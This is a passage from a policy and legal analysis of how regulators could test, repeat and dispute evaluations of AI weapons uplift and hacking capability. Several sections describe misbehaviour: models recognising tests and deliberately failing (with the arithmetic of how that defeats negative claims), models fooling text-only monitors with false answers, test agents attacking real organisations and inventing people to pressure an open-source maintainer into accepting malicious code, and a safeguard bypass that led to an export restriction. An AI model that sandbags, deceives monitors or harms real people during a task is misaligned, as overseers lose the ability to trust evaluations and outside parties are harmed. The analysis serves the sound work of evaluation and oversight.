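Hong and colleagues enrolled 153 people because they expected far more of them to succeed than did. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The specialists and expert forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the completion rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The experts expected AI to more than double the completion rate, which is also a warning to any agency that would rely on expert opinion where trials are missing.

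A trial can be much smaller if more people reach the outcome it measures. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, for example, takes only about 40 people in each group. Researchers can therefore run a smaller trial by counting intermediate steps instead of finished work, but the result is then weaker evidence about whether anyone could finish.

### How a developer could attack a positive result

Suppose an agency had run Zhang and colleagues' study itself and used it to restrict a model. The developer could start by challenging the headline claim that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is a ratio of odds (successes per failure). The ratio of the accuracies themselves, 17% to 5%, is about 3.4. The agency should correct the claim, because the smaller number is still large and defending the wrong one would damage its credibility.

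Next the developer could attack how the study was run. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without a chatbot in a fixed order rather than a random one. Most of them were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues say this removed the incentive to cheat, but it also removed a reason to keep going for hours without a chatbot. The agency could answer that differences in ability can't account for the gap, because the same ten people worked under both conditions, and that luck can't either, because an interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is far from 1. The agency would have no good answer to the objection about effort, and would do better to pay for correct answers in the next study.

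The developer's more damaging objection is about what the tasks measure. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%, so the uplift may come mostly from novices copying the models' answers. On one virology task, where both groups received the key scientific paper, the group without models did slightly better (58% against 53%), so the developer could argue that the study measured help with finding literature. The agency's best reply is that a beginner with bad intentions can copy answers too, and that the study supports the claim that models give novices specialist knowledge they would otherwise struggle to find. The agency should not claim that novices could then make a weapon, because the study doesn't support that. The Fifth Circuit's treatment of the single rat study in the formaldehyde foam case is another reason not to base a ban on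 one trial.

A positive laboratory result would be harder to attack on relevance, but the developer could look for changes made after the trial began. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial had ended, and registered their statistical plan after it had begun. They also used one-sided tests, as EPA did in its assessment of secondhand smoke. They have a better defence than EPA had, because they made both decisions before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used models. They also disclosed the changes.

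### How a regulator could attack a null result

A developer might cite the laboratory trial as proof that AI does not help novices, and the regulator should respond that the trial's interval includes a risk ratio of 2.62. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded without models, that ratio gives a completion rate of about 17%. The interval also includes the 2.53 from Anthropic's trial. The developer's best reply is that the trial doesn't prove an increase either. The pooled estimate makes a risk ratio much above 2.6 unlikely, at least for those models, and an agency that must show a significant risk can't meet its burden by pointing out that a trial was too small. That reply works under a statute like OSHA's, but not under a law that makes the developer prove safety.

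The regulator could add that four hours of training in using AI is less than a determined attacker would put in, and that two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to them. The developer can answer that participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which weakens the developer's answer.

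Reflection's conclusion is much easier to attack. Reflection tested 20 people and concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't show this, because uplift is measured against working without AI, and no participant worked without it. The sample was also very small. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, and only one of the ten Beam users scored above zero. The true share of such people who could score above zero with Beam might therefore be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

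Reflection could reply that it was mainly asking whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models anyone can already download. Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for that question, and the trial gives no sign that Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3. But comparing each model only with its predecessors can hide a gradual increase in danger. If five successive releases each made novices 20% more likely to succeed than the previous release did, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would multiply the chance of success by about 2.5.

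Amazon's trial was far larger, but its weak point is the rule that an increase had to reach ten percentage points to count. In biology, the lowest average ratings from a panel of experts were a 7% chance that plans made with the model would deliver the weapon and a 2.6% chance that they would cause mass casualties. On those two measures, no increase could have reached ten points, even if the plans made without the model had no chance of success. Amazon could reply that the rule covered many other measures, such as the accuracy of each step, and that it did detect material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and retested until the model fell below the thresholds. This is good evidence that the company did not design the rule to produce a null result. A regulator would still want the biological results as estimates with intervals, because a pass or fail doesn't show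 how close the model came to the threshold.

### The standards that researchers have proposed

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that its testing centre, CAISSI, had opened a draft on these trials for comment on November 24, 2026. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses for advanced AI. The draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Even the final version would not bind developers unless Congress or another agency adopted it. It would matter legally because a petitioner could measure the government's own work against it, as with CAISI's draft on benchmarks. The trials so far disagree most about what to compare a model with and how much uplift is enough to matter, so a settled federal practice would help an agency most on those two choices.

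The other proposals are also voluntary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics. These include keeping the model version fixed, checking whether the comparison group secretly used AI, stating which people and tasks the result covers, and reporting the size of an effect with its uncertainty interval. Hong and colleagues did check for secret AI use. Only four of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to it, and leaving them out changed no conclusion. But they added GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 partway through instead of keeping the models fixed. They could argue that a real attacker would have switched too. Updating the models brings a trial closer to what people actually do but makes it harder to interpret and repeat.

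The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for a new causal claim, a p-value of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The result from Zhang and colleagues would pass easily, but the trial in the example above would need about 730 people in each group instead of 430. The stricter threshold protects developers from false alarms. It also produces more null results, so an official who reads a null result as evidence of safety would be misled more often.

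In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, the reporting standard written specifically for chemical and biological tests of AI models. It asks developers to report what threat a test represents, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how people do on the same test. According to Gupta and colleagues, no company's model report met all of STREAM's criteria. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that STREAM excludes randomised trials, so the standard does not cover the most persuasive kind of biological evidence.

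### Withheld details and the Information Quality Act

Nobody can safely publish everything from these trials, because a good attack plan and the key used to grade it could both help an attacker. If a government agency ran such a trial, or relied on a company's, the "compelling interests" exception in OMB's guidelines would almost certainly let it withhold both if it ran robustness checks.

But much of the material is harmless, so an agency could publish each participant's score and group, the weight of each item in the grading key and the statistical code. An outsider could then recalculate the averages and intervals, which is most of what OMB means by reproducing an analytic result. The outsider could not check whether the graders had marked the plans correctly, so robustness checks would matter there. Amazon's design already includes a good one, in which at least two technical and two operational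 experts graded each plan and another stepped in if their scores were far apart. In Reflection's trial, one expert applied the key.

The experts who wrote Reflection's grading key left out several important items so that the key itself would not be dangerous. The omissions affected the scores as well as what was published, because a plan could neither gain nor lose marks on the steps that decide whether it would work. Reanalyzing the scores later could not fix this. It would be safer to grade with the full key under security controls and publish a redacted version. Specialists with clearance could then regrade a sample of the plans and publish how often they agreed with the original marks.

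Repeating a whole trial is harder, partly because the biology is hazardous and partly because companies update or withdraw their models, so a critic may be unable to give new participants the same one. Open weights help, but Reflection AI tested a pre-launch version of Beam, which may differ from the one people can download. An agency that plans to rely on a company's trial could ask the company to keep a copy of the tested version, so that someone else can repeat the trial under the same confidentiality rules.

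## Repeating tests of hacking and autonomous work

An agent test is much easier to repeat than a trial with human novices, because a second team has no volunteers to recruit. The information-quality rules don't generally require anyone to repeat the test. But repeat runs often give different numbers, and if one does, the developer will point it out.

### What repeated tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In one exercise, "The Last Ones", an agent has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It never completed a second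 exercise, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts at the first exercise and three of ten at the second. The rise from three successes to six on the first exercise could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. The finding that the model could take over a small, undefended network held up when AISI repeated the test, but "cannot complete Cooling Tower" was out of date within weeks. AISI had warned that the earlier failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

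Anthropic also published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview. Its numbers can't be compared directly with AISI's, because AISI ran its own exercises and Anthropic relied largely on internal methods. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses this release as an example of claims that outsiders still cannot reproduce, even though it describes the release's disclosure as the most cooperative currently available.

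Joint government testing has had the same limitation. When the American and British institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 together in December 2024, each used its own hacking problems. o1 solved 45% of the 40 American problems and the best earlier model solved 35%, a difference of four problems. On the British problems, o1 did no better than the best earlier model. Both results may well be right, but either side in a dispute over whether o1 was an advance could have cited one of them.

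METR, a research non-profit, has come closest to a real repeat by rerunning its own tests. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

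The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring because GPT-5's old interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt in December and covered in January, even though nobody had changed the model.

The growth rate looks steadier than the individual estimates. AISI found that horizons on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, although the two organisations use different tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But as recently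 as November 2025, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months. An agency would be safest claiming that horizons double within months, and should avoid a rule that depends on one model's exact figure.

### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation is ordinary sampling error. Three successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. An agency can publish the number of attempts with a confidence interval, and run more attempts to narrow it. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. METR's suite of about 230 tasks has few long ones, and humans had completed only five of the 31 longest under timed conditions. METR estimated the human completion times for the rest.

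Researchers disagree about whether errors in those human times make models' horizons too high or too low. In March 2026, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% was possible. ErnestScribbler found that counting the humans who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's analysis came after a statistical mistake had been corrected, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The analysis also found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve would have become steeper. A developer's lawyer could attack a method under which a better performance can earn a lower score. The best defence available is that METR published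 the formula, the data and the alternatives, most of which give results within its very wide intervals.

Elicitation is harder to deal with. Developers switch off their cyber filters for AISI because they trust it. A university team that repeated the test through the public service would probably get refusals and so a lower score. If AISI discloses its settings, the university will at least know why. But nobody can disclose what the model would have done with a better prompt or another month of elicitation work.

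The software around the model also affects results, though perhaps less than developers will claim. METR ran its old tasks with five models under both its own system, Vivaria, and AISI's open-source system, Inspect. Under Inspect, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Task scores differed significantly between the systems only for o3 and GPT-4o, and on the enlarged task set, the three models that METR ran under both systems had nearly identical horizons. Testers can mostly solve this problem by publishing their software or using software that anyone can download.

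A computing budget is even easier to disclose, and a score means little unless readers know the budget. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each of its smaller hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks with that limit, and all six without it. Models now succeed so often without the limit that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In the larger network exercises, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A second team can therefore match the first team's budget, but neither has measured what an attacker with more money could do.

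Automated grading can go wrong without anyone noticing. When METR revised its test suite, it dropped 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors or a model could easily cheat. CAISI found similar cheating in two of the benchmarks it had used on DeepSeek. Disclosing the transcripts works well for catching these errors, because outsiders can grade them again.

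Leaked test items are harder to deal with, because usually only the developer has evidence of whether its model trained on them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, since they came mostly from tasks that involve making code faster or better, which the model also does well elsewhere. That seems reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it. According to an index of company transparency that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, no major developer adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with tests. A developer that challenges an agency's result over leaks should therefore have to show what was in its training data. In the meantime, the agency can report the score with and without the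 public items, as METR did.

Disclosure doesn't help much once the developer changes or withdraws a model. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer available. Its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, when it had an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on November 9, and METR published its summary the same day (METR, 2026). If a report names the version tested, a second team can see that theirs is different, but they would need a stored copy of the tested version to repeat the test.

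A team can also reproduce a number exactly and learn little about what it means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Tasks that take people two minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

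Performance at real work may be lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard it expects of an employee. An agency that cites a horizon should describe it as a result on a particular set of tasks, as AISI does.

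### How many failures a negative claim needs

Anyone who claims that a model can't do a task has to say how rare success must be. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the claim into a one-sided test. The evaluator picks a limit *p*₀ on the success rate, runs *n* independent trials and counts *k* successes. The claim that the true rate is below *p*₀ passes if a model with a rate of exactly *p*₀ would have at most a 5% chance of *k* or fewer successes.

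The calculation that gave a limit of 5% after 60 straight failures gives about 5.8% after 50. A single success in the 50 raises the limit to 9.1%. An evaluator needs ln 0.05/ln 0.999, or about 3,000, failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 0.1%. Those attempts could take 300 billion tokens if each used up to 100 million, as in AISI's network exercises.

Even with 3,000 trials, a model whose true success rate was 0.05%, half the limit, would succeed at least once in 78% of evaluations, so the claim would usually fail despite being true. To make a safe model likely to pass, the evaluator has to plan for more trials and allow a few successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials for the thresholds in the policy claims attached to them.

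They also suggest using the sequential probability ratio test to reduce the number of trials. The evaluator updates the evidence after every attempt and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 5%, with a 5% risk of error each way. Each failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the evidence for 1% by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The evaluator can stop and accept the lower rate when the product reaches 19, which takes 72 failures in a row. Each success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed. If the true rate is 1%, the test ends after about 110 trials on average, compared with about 180 for a test of fixed size. This reduction is close to the maximum of 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report. A regulator should insist that the developer fix the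 stopping rule in advance, because otherwise the developer could keep testing until the results look good and stop there.

Testing for many capabilities makes false reassurance more likely. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten capabilities, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a 0.1% success rate from about 3,000 to about 5,300.

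All of these figures assume independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail the same exercise every time, so its fiftieth failure tells the evaluator almost nothing new. If the evaluator makes *m* attempts at each task, and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task, then *n* attempts are worth only about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Here is what that does to 3,000 failures, made up of 50 attempts at each of 60 tasks:

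| Correlation between attempts at the same task | Equivalent independent trials | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | about 510 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | about 120 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

METR assumed a correlation of 0.1 in one of its alternative analyses. An evaluator who has seen only failures can't estimate the correlation, because results that never vary contain no information about it. The cautious choice is to count tasks instead of attempts and claim "below 4.9%".

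The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model is very reliable. In an article on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks containing errors. If broken tasks kept every model from scoring above 98%, METR would have to report that no model had a 99% horizon.

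A negative claim also needs tasks that the model fails, and evaluators are running out of those. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, and couldn't find one. It still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer that has to prove safety may soon have only expert judgement to offer, and courts will want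 to know what the experts relied on.

### When a model recognises the test

More trials don't help if the model holds back because it knows it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report concluded in 2026 that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly", as Vishwarupe and colleagues quote it. Developers had already reported signs of this in their system cards. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in one automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often.

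Let *p* be the rate at which a model could succeed if it tried, and let *q* be the share of those successes that it deliberately turns into failures because it recognises the test. The evaluator then sees a success rate of *p*(1 − *q*). Fifty failures in a row show that this rate is below 5.8%, so *p* is below 5.8%/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.5, the limit on *p* is 11.6%. If *q* is 0.9, the limit is 58%, and if *q* is above about 0.94, the failures put no limit on *p*. The evaluator can't work out *q* from the results, and even if the same test is run 3,000 times, the model may fail deliberately each time.

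A success is much safer evidence than a failure. A model that takes over a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the exercise. This holds only if the grader checks a real result, such as a captured file. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave deliberately false answers that looked harmful and fooled every monitor that judged only the text. On a written test, a model could therefore look more dangerous than it is.

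A model's awareness that it is being tested matters differently when the claim is about what the model is inclined to do. If an agent attacks a company because it thinks the company is fictional, the attack shows ability but is weaker evidence that the agent would knowingly attack a real one. Good behaviour in an obvious test is also poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A developer that relies on a negative result should at least report how often the model mentioned being tested, what the testers did to make the test realistic, and whether further training on the task changed the result. This information would not fully answer the objection, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

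### A proposal for the NeurIPS conference

Researchers publish many of the methods behind safety claims at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues want the conference to require reproducibility from papers that themselves make safety claims. They complain of an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. A paper reporting a score on an image-recognition test usually comes with code and data, while a finding that a model gives no dangerous help with biology may come with only a paragraph of prose.

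Their rule would cover published claims about the safety, controllability or societal risk of a highly capable general-purpose model, if they are likely to inform governance, standards or procurement. A model counts if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A smaller model counts if the paper tests whether it can help with weapons of mass destruction, hack autonomously, replicate itself or deceive strategically, whatever the result. A benchmark score alone is exempt unless the paper uses it to argue for a decision, such as releasing the model.

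They sort the claims into five types:

| Type of claim | Example | What authors usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts and the raters' instructions |
| Alignment improvement | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | The reward model and the evaluation software |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no uplift above the threshold | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
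| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks and the marking rubric |
| Risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Most of the method |

By default, authors would publish whatever others need to rerun the evaluation. If publication would be dangerous, they could show the material to a confidential panel instead, and the claim could still count as strong evidence, with qualifications. If they couldn't show it even to a panel, they could mention the result as context but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. All authors would also list their safety claims and state the model version tested, the test conditions, and the uncertainty. NeurIPS would start with a checklist in the first year, try out the panel on at most five papers in the second, and add labels and penalties in the third.

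Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. The first is that dangerous material must stay secret. They reply that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine secret material without publishing it. This is convincing, and OMB's guidelines suggest a similar arrangement. Another objection is that evaluations don't match real use, so reproducing them proves little. They reply that a statement of scope at least makes the mismatch traceable. This is true, but it doesn't reduce the mismatch.

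Critics might also say that the panel could leak secrets or fall under the companies' influence. The proposed safeguards are access logs, fixed three-year terms and a ban on members reviewing anyone they have worked with in the past five years. The field is so small that this ban could exclude many qualified reviewers.

The two remaining objections are that companies might stay away from the conference or might not need it. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their best technical work to NeurIPS because they want the legitimacy, and that a claim that can't survive even confidential review deserves suspicion. But companies make most of their important safety claims in system cards, which they don't submit to any conference, so the proposal would directly affect few of those claims.

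It could still matter in a legal dispute, much as NIST's draft guidance could. Its most useful part is the limit on claims that nobody can check. If a regulator adopted that limit, a developer could no longer rely on a secret test to show that its model is safe. The regulator would have to follow the same rule, so CAISI, for example, would need to let outsiders review its private PortBench tasks.

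### Who can repeat the tests

Outside testers usually need the developer's permission to test a new model before its release. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is more disclosure than most company-approved research includes. But an agency that relied on METR's conclusions would have trouble defending them in court, because it could not put the most important evidence in the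 record.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI, though a government body, has no legal power to make companies share their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An American official called this the normal policy for new frontier models. If the policy continues, AISI, the best-placed foreign team, may have to wait until after a model's release to check an American result.

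Companies also don't have to act on what testers find. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and independent organisations. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so 86% probably overstates how often they did nothing. But so few documented responses suggest that an agency can't count on a developer's later changes to confirm that a finding was right.

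Repeating a dangerous test can also harm people outside it. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

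A developer could challenge AISI's account on several grounds. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by breaking the rules. AISI noted that agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the right instructions, but it didn't claim to know how often this would happen elsewhere. It also couldn't be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, so treating the 122 runs as separate trials would overstate the evidence.

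AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations after the incident. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its testing, after teams had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how they design evaluations. These precautions make the July exercise harder to repeat exactly. If a model does worse under the new rules, it may be less capable, or it may only have lost tools that a real attacker would still have. AISI can publish both sets of conditions, but it can't safely restore the old ones to find out which explanation is right.

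## The June 2026 export restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days because it feared people could use them for hacking. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The department did not publish the tests behind its decision, so outsiders could not repeat them.

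### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to the think tank CEPA, the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

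Two weeks later Lutnick dropped the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick withdrew the whole restriction on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restriction if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

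### Two accounts of the evidence

The government has said little about its evidence. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restriction but cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026). The fullest early explanation came from David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March. In his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a partner that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

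In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the testing centre at NIST. His answers, as S&P Global (2026) reports them, don't establish whether CAISI had tested the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter.

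Anthropic's account is more detailed, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 12, 2026) says that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had given the company only "verbal evidence". The statement does not mention any earlier request to withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

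If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do with those particular flaws. But this doesn't rule out that the same bypass might work for harder tasks, and Anthropic itself described the model behind the safeguards as better at hacking than any other. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the government's case that if people can easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose the kind of national security risk that would prompt intervention with other technologies.

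One experiment could have largely settled whether the government's alarm was justified. Testers would collect vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models can't, then try the bypass on Fable 5 with each of them. If it worked on a good share, the alarm would be justified. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not report how many harder tasks it tried.

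Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in thousands of hours of testing by the company, the two governments and private firms. Because this is a negative claim, its strength depends on how thoroughly the testers searched. A narrow bypass doesn't refute it, and Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

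Anthropic objected mainly to the standard. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nearly every new release in the industry would be stopped. That is a strong argument against a general rule. The government could have replied that most models have much less dangerous abilities behind their safeguards, but it would then have needed to show that this bypass gave access to the more dangerous ones.

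### The new safeguards and the retest

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

Anthropic did not say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. Supporting a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 consecutive blocked attempts. Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which should make repeated attempts easier to catch.

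CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, but the public account of its conclusions comes from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI also thought this of the old safeguards, the restriction is harder to explain. But generally strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, and Anthropic did not report any of CAISI's results on the bypass.

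Lutnick's announcement included no results either, only a reference to the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The department may have lifted the restrictions because the classifier worked or because Anthropic had promised closer cooperation.

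Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily someone could find the technique. In June, such a scale would have made the government say whether it thought the bypass was broad, powerful or merely easy to use, though it would not have decided who was right.

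### The "is-informed" letter

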